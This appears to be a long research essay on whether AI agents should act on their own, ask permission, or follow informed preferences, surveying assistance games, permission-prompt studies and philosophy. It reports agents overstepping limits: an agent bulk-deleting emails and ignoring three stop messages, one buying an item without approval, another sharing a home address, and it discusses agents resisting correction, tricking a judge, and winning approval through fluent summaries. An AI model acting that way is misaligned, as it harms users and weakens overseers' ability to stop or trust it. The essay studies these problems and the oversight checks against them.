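The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant to her decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, an agent has code that would delete files from a person's computer. She knows whether her operating system is old or new, and the agent knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

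| Value of running the code | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| She has the old system | 3 | −5 |
| She has the new system | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always waits for her decision, she can't tell which kind of code it has. Her best policy is to approve on the new system and refuse on the old one, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the agent instead runs code for the old system without asking, and waits only when it has code for the new one, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best plan has the agent act without her approval half the time, even though it shares her goals exactly and she never makes a mistake.

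If the agent can tell her which kind of code it has, she can approve only the two matching combinations. The average rises to 2, and the agent can always wait. More generally, Garber and colleagues prove that an agent that can pass on everything it knows never has to act alone. But if it can pass on only part of what it knows, letting it say more can make it wait less often. In some games they construct, one more possible message changes the agent's best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting. Giving the person more information of her own can also lead the agent to wait less often.

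The agent's behaviour gets her a better result according to the payoffs in the table, so by that measure nobody should object to it. Garber and colleagues warn, though, that the payoffs may leave out things people care about, in which case a policy that scores well could include acting without approval when she would have wanted a say. They also don't know how often their more surprising examples would occur in practice.

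The traveller and her agent are in a similar position. She knows about the wedding, and the agent may have data on how often passengers miss the connection in Chicago. She could judge the flight much better if the agent gave her the arrival time and the chance of missing the connection, instead of asking only "Book this flight?"

Garber and colleagues keep three other assumptions from the original game: the players meet only once, the person is rational, and taking up her attention has no downside. Freedman and Gleave found that small changes to any of these can make the agent resist correction (*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, 2022). They suggest that agents which accept correction most of the time may still avoid the worst outcomes.

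### A helper in Minecraft

Assistance games are hard to solve because the agent has to plan while unsure of its goal. Earlier researchers tried games with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a game with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person builds a house in the video game Minecraft from a plan only she can see, and an assistant helps. Both gain a point for each block that brings the building closer to the plan and lose a point for each wrong one.

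When trained with a standard reinforcement learning method, the assistant learned to do almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. It helped slightly more when the researchers rewarded it only for its own blocks. But they warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to keep the person from building so that it could earn the reward itself.

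AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. A neural network uses everything that has happened so far to estimate which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search program adapted from AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, then compares possible actions using these estimates.

The assistant also needed simulated people to practise with. Simulated builders trained only to score points worked much faster than real people and were bad at predicting real people's actions. Others trained to imitate recordings of five people predicted actions well but built too slowly. The best assistants had practised with builders that combined imitation with planning, which is further evidence that assistants help less when they rely on a poor model of people.

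Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with an assistant trained more like a chatbot, which first learned to predict what builders do and then to imitate an expert helper. In tests with a simulated partner, AssistanceZero built about 26% of the house and reduced the partner's actions from 245 to 179. The chatbot-style assistant built about 3% and saved the partner four actions.

Sixteen people then tried both AI assistants. Each built the same house five times. The first build was for practice, and the other four were in random order: alone, with each assistant, and with an experienced human player. They rated the imitator's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human's at 4.0. With AssistanceZero, they placed and broke significantly fewer blocks than when building alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced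 blocks, it often removed the other misplaced ones.

The imitator learned from only nine recorded sessions of expert help, so a better-trained one might have narrowed the gap. The researchers didn't test an assistant trained on human ratings, because they found it hard to judge single moves such as a step to the left.

AssistanceZero is also relevant to the argument between Russell and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky complained in 2022 that nobody knew how to give modern AI systems a goal of this kind. Russell, who helped create AssistanceZero, replied that AlphaZero already combined learning with an explicit search for a goal. Yudkowsky granted that this works for simple, clearly defined goals in artificial worlds. A Minecraft house is such a goal, because the plan is exact and never changes, and a program can count the mistakes. The traveller has no such plan for her holiday. The experiment therefore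 shows that assistance games can work with a huge number of possible goals, but not yet that they can work with vague ones.

Laidlaw and colleagues outline a version for language models as future work. Chat messages would be the moves, and written task descriptions would be the hidden goals. One language model would play the person, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would then improve its score by asking about the task, but not by tricking the simulated person. It could still improve its score by tricking the judge, and it could also learn to serve simulated people better than real ones.

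### When is a question worth asking?

Such training might make agents ask more questions. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that current methods discourage questions, because raters usually judge one reply at a time and the benefit of a question comes only later. In AuthorizationBench, agents consulted their principal in fewer than a third of runs, though its tasks tested the limits of their authority more than their response to vague instructions.

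An agent shouldn't ask about everything, since questions take up the person's time. In the ticket example, a question that the traveller always answers correctly raises the expected value from 2.8 to 6, so it is worth asking only if interrupting her reduces that value by less than 3.2.

The same calculation works in dollars for the two flights to Washington. The fast flight is better by $435 if an hour is worth $15 to her, and the slow one is better by $83 if an hour is worth $1. Without asking, the agent would book whichever flight is better on average given its beliefs. Asking is worth the average loss that a correct answer would prevent. Suppose each interruption costs her $10.

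| Agent's estimate that an hour is worth $15 | Books without asking | Value of a correct answer | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | slow flight | $8.70 | no |
| 16% | slow flight, by a few cents | about $70 | yes |
| 50% | fast flight | $41.50 | yes |
| 95% | fast flight | $4.15 | no |

A question has value only if the answer could change what the agent does. The agent is most unsure about the value of her time at 50%, but the question is worth most at 16%, where the agent rates the flights almost equally.

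Asking is worth much less if her answers are unreliable. If the agent starts at 50% and she answers wrongly one time in ten, the value of asking falls from $41.50 to $15.60. If she answers wrongly one time in five, it falls to zero, because even after she said that an hour was worth $1, the agent would assign a 20% chance to $15, which is enough to make it book the fast flight. This is another reason to show her the two flights instead of asking her to name a price.

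The table treats each trip separately, but her answer about the value of an hour would also be useful for later trips. At 95%, asking isn't worth $10 for one booking, but it might be for her next five. An answer about when she must arrive for the wedding is useful only once. Asking 20 questions about one trip would also use $200 worth of her attention.

A more serious problem is that the agent can calculate the value of a question only for possibilities it has generated. If those don't include her needing to arrive by a certain time, it will assign no value to asking about that. Ma and colleagues' system for inferring goals from conversation had a similar problem, because it was much better at choosing among possible answers than at generating them.

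An agent can partly avoid this problem by showing the person its assumptions. In an example from Long and Chilton, a user at Columbia University asks for an "affordable and convenient" flight to the Washington area. The agent asks whether a flight from LaGuardia for under $400, leaving between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m., would work, and explains why it chose those airports. The user can then correct the price, the times or the airports, even if the agent had no doubts about them. She might also notice that the agent hasn't mentioned when she needs to arrive. Long and Chilton argue for questions like this but don't test them.

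The calculation also can't show whether the agent is allowed to act. An agent that is 95% sure its user wouldn't mind it charging her personal card might decide that asking isn't worth the interruption, but even if she wouldn't mind, she hasn't given it permission.

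## Can a person's permission or veto keep an agent in bounds?

An agent usually gets permission by pausing before an action and asking the person to approve it. Her answer is a useful check only if she can see what matters about the action, attends to it, and can stop the action in time. Her answer is also not a useful check if developers train the agent to win her approval.

### What the prompt shows

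A request can look harmless when the problem lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so nothing in the request shows that it breaks the user's instruction.

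The researchers asked 80 volunteers to review requests like this, with 20 people using each of four kinds of prompt. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details as well, such as the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
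| The user's original instruction and a log of every step as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect seemed to help further, but the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The fullest prompt also took twice as long to answer as the shortest. Someone answering 100 prompts a day would spend about 55 minutes on them instead of 27, and would still approve almost a quarter of the bad requests.

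To show the traveller the combined effect, the prompt might read, "Your flight lands on Sunday, the day after your sister's wedding." But the system can only point out this conflict if it has the date of the wedding.

### How closely people read

Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company published this figure in August to justify replacing most of the prompts with an automated reviewer, which allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. The figure doesn't prove that users weren't paying attention, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if only three requests in 100 deserved a refusal.

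Anthropic has better evidence from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a specially built environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, while the automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. People also caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

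The testers had no code of their own to lose, so developers working on real projects might be more careful. The comparison also counts only missed dangers, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* partly addresses this second problem with a test in which the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees.

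People refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated reviewer allowed. If both had reviewed every command, they would together have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous ones, barely more than the automated reviewer did alone. In the off-switch game, a traveller who always judged correctly raised the expected value of a doubtful ticket from 2.8 to 6. If she approved every good ticket but stopped only 13.6% of the bad ones, she would raise it to about 3.2.

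Software practitioners report being somewhat more careful. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) interviewed 18 of them and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the point of using an agent to save time.

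Most people in the survey said they were selective. For example, 77% said they look more closely at requests to change or delete files or to gain extra privileges. That would be a sensible use of limited attention, but Anthropic's testers mostly failed to notice even a clearly dangerous command. People may overestimate how well they pick out the requests that matter, or practitioners may be more careful with their own files than the testers were with someone else's.

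Salerno and colleagues warn developers not to treat repeated approvals as a preference, because people may be approving requests only because they are tired or facing a deadline. An agent that learned from such approvals would be least cautious with the people who had stopped reading its requests. Refusals are ambiguous too. If the traveller refuses to let an agent open one email, she may object to it opening that email or to it reading her mail at all. Salerno and colleagues therefore suggest that prompts should let people choose between refusing a single action and ruling out a whole approach.

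### Rules written in advance

People could avoid many prompts by deciding in advance what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August with 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, a trip to the airport and travel plans. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other seven were overreach, such as adding $12 travel insurance, reading the user's bank transactions, or announcing publicly that the user was going away.

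Some participants had to approve or refuse every action. Others had help from an AI model, which let eight actions through and referred the other ten to them, including all seven cases of overreach. The remaining participants first wrote their own rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

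| Scheme | People | Average prompts | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model decides what to ask about | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The agent completed nearly all the required actions under every scheme. After correction for multiple comparisons, people's own rules still blocked significantly less overreach than approving each action did, but the difference between these rules and the model-assisted scheme was no longer significant. Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment, but the result was similar when they were excluded.

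The rules did little because most of them only postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and an "ask" rule protects people only if they refuse when prompted. Of the 245 attempts at overreach in this group, 199 led to prompts, and participants approved 133 of these. "Never" rules blocked 31 attempts, and "allow" rules let 15 through.

Participants had some reason for their choice. A rule against all spending would have blocked both the insurance they hadn't asked for and the airport ride they needed. But a rule against reading private information would have stopped only overreach, and only 10 of the 35 participants chose that rule. They didn't know which actions were coming, so they may have wanted to avoid ruling any out in advance.

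The rule-writers approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who had to approve everything and 46% among those with the model's help. The reason for this is less clear. The most cautious rule-writers may have chosen "never" and so received fewer prompts, which would raise the group's approval rate. This can't be the whole explanation, because the rule-writers let through more overreach even when the automatic blocks are included. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risks, but Yan didn't ask for their reasons.

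Yan counts an action as overreach if the assigned task didn't call for it, even when the participant approved it. This probably understates how well the protection worked, because someone who approves travel insurance may have decided to buy it. Similarly, 88% of the people who approved every action were happy for the agent to phone the airport to confirm a flight. Other approvals are harder to explain this way. Before the simulated day, participants had said which kinds of action an agent should never take on its own initiative. When the rule-writers later received prompts for such actions, they approved 24 of 56. They also felt no less in control than the other participants.

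In the model-assisted scheme, the model identified every case of overreach and cut the prompts from 18 to 10, but people still approved almost half of the overreach, so the number of prompts is only part of the problem. Reducing prompts might help more over a long working day, because 18 may be too few to tire anyone.

### When the check isn't there

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked an agent to suggest which emails in her inbox she could archive or delete. She was using OpenClaw, the program Andrew Bird used to book his gym classes. According to her account, reproduced in Willison (2026), she had told the agent "don't action until I tell you to", and this had worked well on a small test inbox. But her real inbox was so large that the program had to condense its record of the conversation, and in doing so it lost her instruction.

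The agent started deleting emails in bulk. Yue asked from her phone what it was doing, then told it to stop three times in three minutes, but it carried on. She had to run to the computer to shut it down, as AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also records. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director* reports that readers later told her OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop" message. Her messages had all contained other words, as in "STOP OPENCLAW". If the readers were right, OpenClaw had a working stop command that she didn't know how to use.

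Yue's request to wait was evidence of what she wanted, but it could prevent a deletion only while the agent remembered and followed it. A check, such as blocking deletions until she confirmed them, would have kept working without the agent's cooperation. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 28 of them, the agent had lost an instruction from its working memory, as in Yue's case, and in 38 it still had the instruction but ignored it.

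Other people have had a permission system that didn't cover what the agent did. In autumn 2026, Annica Benning, a communications professional in San Francisco, asked an agent made by the start-up Instinct to suggest replacements for a swimsuit she had returned. It sent her a link to approve its choice. She says she never approved it, but the agent bought a bikini and she couldn't cancel the order. She told The Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by Mint, that the approval links applied to credit cards and this purchase used store credit. The designers had apparently tied approval to the payment method, whereas Benning thought every purchase needed it.

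Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, switched off a check on an AI agent without realising it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), he asked Meta's agent Muse to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse accepted an offer and gave Robb's home address to the buyer. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse messaged him from Robb's account, also without Robb's knowledge, saying "Yep, I'm here!" Robb had chosen "always allow" when he connected Muse to his Marketplace profile, which included the address, but he still expected it to ask before accepting offers or sharing where he lived.

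Meta said it had found no breach of its privacy controls and would make the permission prompt clearer, according to Mint. Meta could be right about its controls, since Robb did give the permission. But he gave it once, before there was a buyer or an offer to consider, and it covered more than he understood.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 incidents and concludes that what users can know, see, stop and undo depends on how the agent is set up as well as on the model. A more capable model might have handled Yue's inbox better, but Benning still wouldn't have known which payments needed her approval, and Robb still wouldn't have seen what he was agreeing to.

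### When approvals become training data

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, worry about developers treating approvals as a sign of success. A tired person approves quickly, especially if the agent's explanation is fluent. An agent trained to get more approvals may therefore learn to write confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim. People would then read even less carefully, which would make their approvals even worse training data.

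They present this as a risk and haven't measured it, but the flattery that followed OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings suggests the risk is realistic. Developers can avoid the problem by keeping approvals out of training, or by checking them against an independent measure of whether the person reviewed the action properly.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the reviewer notices them, much as Anthropic did in its experiment. An employer could give reviewers who miss the errors a break or move them to other work. This would be harder at home, where the traveller has nobody to take over from her and may not like being tested by her own agent.

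### Fewer decisions, reversible actions and automated review

One remedy is to ask people about larger pieces of work. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, compared with 3% of its requests to take single actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That is plausible, but people may also reject a plan just to change a detail, and plans may be wrong more often than single actions.

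Approving a plan also protects people only if the agent follows it, and users on Reddit often complained about agents that departed from approved plans. A separate program would have to compare each action with the plan. If people wait to check until all the work is finished, an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes an experiment with 48 people in which confirming the agent's work at intermediate steps reduced the time to finish a task by 13.5%, and 81% of the participants preferred this approach.

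It would make sense for the traveller to approve the itinerary and the payment together. The agent could compare fares and read timetables without asking, since these steps don't commit her to anything. If it asked about each one, she would be less likely to read the request to approve the booking.

Another remedy is to make actions reversible, so that a mistaken approval does less damage. In 105 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the way users reviewed actions contributed to the problem. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompts gave too little information. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. The agent can see what each command did and undo its own mistakes, and the user reviews the remaining changes at the end.

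They tested the system on 11 tasks in which a command had a hidden destructive effect. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes, but would have to notice them first. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people miss small but important errors when they read through a log of an agent's steps. The final review would therefore need to show clearly what had changed, not just list everything the agent did.

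Some actions can't be undone. Once an agent has sent Robb's address to the buyer or a password to someone else, it can't take that information back, so Zhong and colleagues' system still asks before the agent opens sensitive files. Other actions can be made reversible for a price. If a refundable ticket to Washington costs $40 more, the traveller could pay the extra for time to check the itinerary properly. That would be worthwhile if she would otherwise approve it unread, but only if she checks it before the refund period ends.

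An automated reviewer doesn't get tired as people do, but its designers must still decide whether it should block dangerous actions, unauthorised ones, or both. Anthropic instructs its reviewer to consider both. The instructions list kinds of action to block, such as destroying data or sending it to outsiders. Under these instructions, a user's goal doesn't authorise every way of reaching it, so anything the agent chooses by itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve something.

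An early version of the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which agents went further than their users wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to clean up some work as permission to overwrite that work's history. Like the agent, the reviewer has to interpret what people say and can make the same kind of mistake. Its decision is an estimate of what the person has authorised, so it can't fully replace the person's own decision.

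In the traveller's case, an automated reviewer could reasonably block a payment from her employer's card, because she never said the agent could use it. But if she had asked for the cheapest flight and the wedding appeared only in her calendar, a reviewer that read only her messages would probably let the agent book a flight that arrived a day late. Anthropic announced in October that it would make automated review the default in most of its Claude apps, but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to important computer systems themselves. The traveller would be more likely to notice the arrival date if the agent hadn't already asked her to approve 50 smaller things.

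## Should an agent follow what a person would want if better informed?

The traveller can read every approval request carefully and still approve a flight she wouldn't want if she knew more. She approves the tight connection in Chicago because she thinks the risk of missing it is 2% when it is 15%. An agent that followed her informed preference, meaning what she would want with full information and clear reasoning, would book the longer connection.

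Informed preferences are an appealing target because they let the agent correct for a person's mistakes without imposing anyone else's values. If a traveler dislikes missing flights but misjudges the odds of missing one, the agent can use the correct odds without having to decide that punctuality is good for her.

### Brandt, Railton and Yudkowsky

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed to test desires by what he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly and vividly calls the relevant facts to mind, without anyone praising or pressuring her, and a desire is rational if it survives. The traveller's liking for tight connections would probably fade once she had pictured missing her flight often enough. But vividness can also change desires that don't rest on an error. If she pictured plane crashes just as often, she might stop wanting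 to fly, although she has known all along how rare they are.

Peter Railton added a step in 1986 by asking what a fully informed version of a person would want her actual, less informed self to want. In his example, Lonnie feels miserable while travelling abroad and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse, so a better-informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids. The extra step matters because a fully informed person's needs differ from those of her actual self. Someone who knew every street in Washington would have no use for a map, but she would want her actual self to carry one.

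Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied a similar idea to AI, proposing that a superintelligent system act on what humanity as a whole would want under better conditions. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* restricts the proposal to extremely advanced AI that its builders are extremely confident they can align. But the proposal starts from individuals, so it is also relevant to an agent with one principal.

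Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred has decided on box A but his "volition" is for box B, because he would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. Volition also covers what a person would want if he thought faster and were more the person he wished to be. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and would be horrified once his hatred faded, his volition doesn't include the murder.

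A helper who knows Fred's volition still has to decide what to do. Yudkowsky points out that the helper could advise Fred, let him look inside the boxes, hand him box B, secretly move the diamond into box A, or leave him to learn from his mistake.

Some volitions are also harder to work out than others. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for how unpredictable the result is, and "muddle" for contradictions, as when someone would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. For the traveller, it might look like this:

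| Distance | Her reaction to an explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Short | she readily agrees | she would avoid the tight connection if she knew the odds |
| Medium | she agrees after long study and argument | she would give up most flying after a year of reading about the climate |
| Long | she can't make sense of it | she would want something for which she has no concepts yet |

### Comparing lives that one person can't combine

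As informed preferences move further from a person's actual ones, they face an objection that the philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati developed in the 1990s. Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) begins with choices between a religious and a secular life, or a life in the arts and one in business. Each life would make someone a different person, with different loves and hates. To judge which would be best for her, her informed self would have to know what living each life is like and then compare them.

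Sobel argued in 1994 that a person can't compare all the lives she might lead from a single vantage point. Part of living an Amish life is having no first-hand experience of the alternatives, so someone who has already sampled them can't experience that life as the Amish do. She could forget each life before trying the next, but she would have to recover all the memories at the end to compare them. Nobody knows how a person would react to recovering them all at once, or why her reaction should count as a fair judgment.

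Rosati also questioned the informed self's authority. According to a review by Norlin (1995), Rosati argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Someone who had learned what every possible life is like might care about things that mean nothing to the traveller, who could reasonably ask why she should listen to that person.

Railton partly answers the question of authority, because in his account the informed self considers what to want if it were in the actual person's position. A defender can also say that rough comparisons are often enough. People learn about other lives from friends and novels, and most can tell that prison would be worse for them than a life in the arts or business.

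The objection has little force in the example of the Chicago connection, because the traveller needs only one number and hearing it won't change who she is. The objection is much stronger against an agent that steers her toward emigrating or a religious vocation because it predicts that she would be grateful if she understood.

### Is there a consistent chooser underneath?

Economists have found a similar problem with much smaller choices. In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who were given the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. The difference looks irrational because both groups could go home with the mug or the same sums of money, but we can't tell from it which price is the mistake.

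*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) criticises economists who treat inconsistent choices as errors and try to reconstruct what people would have chosen without those errors. It argues that this approach treats people as perfectly consistent choosers trapped inside a shell of faulty psychology. It objects that psychologists have to explain rational choices as well as irrational ones, and that nobody has shown that the mind contains any part that could produce complete and consistent preferences by itself.

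To test the idea, Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes either cake or fruit in a cafeteria, depending on which is at the front of the counter. They then give him unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control, but leave his feelings unchanged. This "SuperReasoner" knows exactly how the fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts don't settle which is better for him, he may still feel drawn to whatever is at the front, and they can find no rule of reasoning that he would break by taking it. So even if an agent worked out what Joe would choose with perfect information, that choice might still depend on the display.

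The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that we can identify some mistakes without assuming an inner chooser. If a woman cares about her health, knows that sugar binges damage it and regrets each one, we can reasonably say that she would choose fruit if fully rational. Infante and colleagues, responding in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), acknowledge that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticized.

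Another defence defines an informed preference as the one a person would have after the smallest change that makes her beliefs, aims and choices consistent. This doesn't require a hidden chooser either, but it may not identify a single preference, because two changes can be equally small. For example, someone who would pay at most $3 for a mug but want at least $7 to sell it could become consistent by changing either price.

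Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical energy because the tariffs are complicated. The traveller's choice of a tight connection is similar, since a false belief explains it. But if she tends to pick whichever hotel the agent lists first, there may be no informed preference to discover. The agent still has to list one hotel first, so it could at least let her decide whether to sort them by price or distance.

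### An estimate that can explain away every protest

Gabriel objected that nobody can observe informed preferences directly. This makes an agent's errors about them hard to correct. The traveller can correct an agent that misjudges what she wants now, but an agent that misjudges what she would want with better information can take her protest as another sign that she is uninformed. Yudkowsky raised a similar worry about Russell's proposal, that an agent confident in a wrong model of someone would learn nothing from her veto.

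The best reply is to test the estimate as a prediction. Suppose the agent predicts that the traveller will choose the longer connection once she knows the risk is 15%. It can tell her the risk and see what she chooses. If she keeps the tight connection, the agent has probably misjudged something else. For example, missing a flight may cost her less than $200, which would make the risk worth taking. After 20 or 30 such tests, she would have some idea of how well the agent predicts her choices.

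This works only when she has little to learn, because the agent can't give her a year's education before each booking. The briefing must also be honest. An agent trained to win her agreement could select the facts most likely to produce it, and her agreement would then be weak evidence of what she would want if she had all the facts.

Yudkowsky set a similar limit for people. He thinks a friend shouldn't go beyond what Fred would readily agree to, because people predict one another badly and are too keen to interfere. He says "that settles it" if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees.

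He recommended that the AI system act readily on a predicted no but be cautious about acting on a predicted yes. If our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, that would be a poor reason to fill our lives with it now, though it could be a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have. When the prediction becomes too chaotic, the system should stop predicting and call a programmer or shut down. Under this rule, an uncertain estimate of the traveller's informed preference could justify a warning or a pause, but not buying a ticket she never asked for.

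### A purchase she expects to regret

Late one evening, the traveller tells her agent to spend $600 on a nonrefundable upgrade to first class, and adds that she will regret it in the morning. She can afford it, and the money is her own.

A paternalist would have the agent refuse to buy the upgrade, or at least wait. The agent doesn't need anyone else's opinion about thrift to justify this, because she herself expects the upgrade to disappoint her, just as an empty box would disappoint Fred. Her desire might also fail Brandt's test if she kept picturing her next credit card bill. And if the price will be the same tomorrow, she would lose almost nothing by waiting, whereas she couldn't undo the purchase.

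An opponent of paternalism would point out that, unlike Fred, she isn't missing any information. She has already taken her regret into account and still wants the seat. If the agent refused, it would be putting what she will want tomorrow ahead of what she is asking for now. She could also be wrong about the regret, or joking, and people regret many things they would do again.

Infante and colleagues give the example of a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The parent is acting for the child's good, but the child isn't making a mistake, because eating chocolate is enjoyable. Similarly, an agent that refused the upgrade might be right about the traveller's welfare, but it should admit that it was overruling her rather than claim to be giving her what she really wanted.

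How the agent tries to change her mind matters too. In a 2010 paper, Hausman and Brynn Welch contrast rational persuasion with methods that exploit flaws in people's decision-making and so weaken their control over their own choices. The agent could remind her that she regretted her last two upgrades, but it shouldn't hide the upgrade option or make it tedious to select.

If the person is an adult and can afford the upgrade, the case for buying it seems stronger. The agent could remind her of her forecast, offer to wait until morning if the price will hold, and buy the upgrade if she still wants it. The decision would be harder if she had previously told the agent to refuse late-night purchases, because it would have to choose between two of her instructions.

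Higher stakes would also change the answer. Yudkowsky imagines a genie that explains why Fred's wish is dangerous, then grants it when Fred angrily orders it to stop arguing. If the wish kills Fred, Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between granting it and shooting him. The stakes are far lower with a first-class seat, but an agent told to empty a pension account might need to give more than one reminder.

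### Deciding for people who can't speak

Doctors and relatives often have to work out what a patient who can't tell them would want. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) describe a 26-year-old woman who suffered a severe brain injury after a cardiac arrest. Six months later, she was in a persistent vegetative state and depended on artificial nutrition and hydration. She had left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagreed about whether she would have wanted this to continue.

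In many countries, the guiding principle in such cases is substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) divides it into the factual question of what the patient would decide in her present circumstances if she were able to, and the moral claim that others should make that decision for her. Substituted judgment idealises the patient much less than Brandt's or Yudkowsky's accounts do, because it hypothetically restores her ability to decide without trying to improve her values.

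Researchers test how well people judge what a patient would want by asking competent adults which treatments they would choose in imagined situations, and separately asking their relatives or other likely decision-makers to predict the answers. In 2006, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed 16 such studies. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* says the review covered 2,595 pairs of people and 151 scenarios. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports that the predictions were right 68% of the time (95% confidence interval 63% to 72%). Accuracy was 79% for scenarios involving the patient's current health but only 58% for dementia. A single informal conversation about the patient's wishes didn't improve accuracy.

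High accuracy can also be misleading. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, relatives and others predicted with 96% accuracy whether a person would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. But 97.5% of the people in the patient's role wanted it, so a stranger who always guessed yes would have been slightly more accurate.

Decision-makers' own views may cause some errors. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) reports that people's own values and their assumptions about life with dementia seemed to influence what they recommended for patients. About 30% of patients also change their end-of-life preferences in unpredictable ways, according to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026).

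The traveller's agent has easier questions, and it usually learns whether she was satisfied. Still, these results suggest that even people who know someone well are poor at predicting what that person would choose in a situation they haven't faced. Substituted judgment is also meant for patients who can't decide for themselves, so it provides no precedent for an agent that overrules a person who can.

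### A predictor trained on the patient's own words

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a Patient Preference Predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) explains that the predictor would use surveys of many people about hypothetical treatments to estimate a patient's wishes from characteristics such as her age, education and religion. Critics objected that even accurate predictions would ignore the patient's own reasons.

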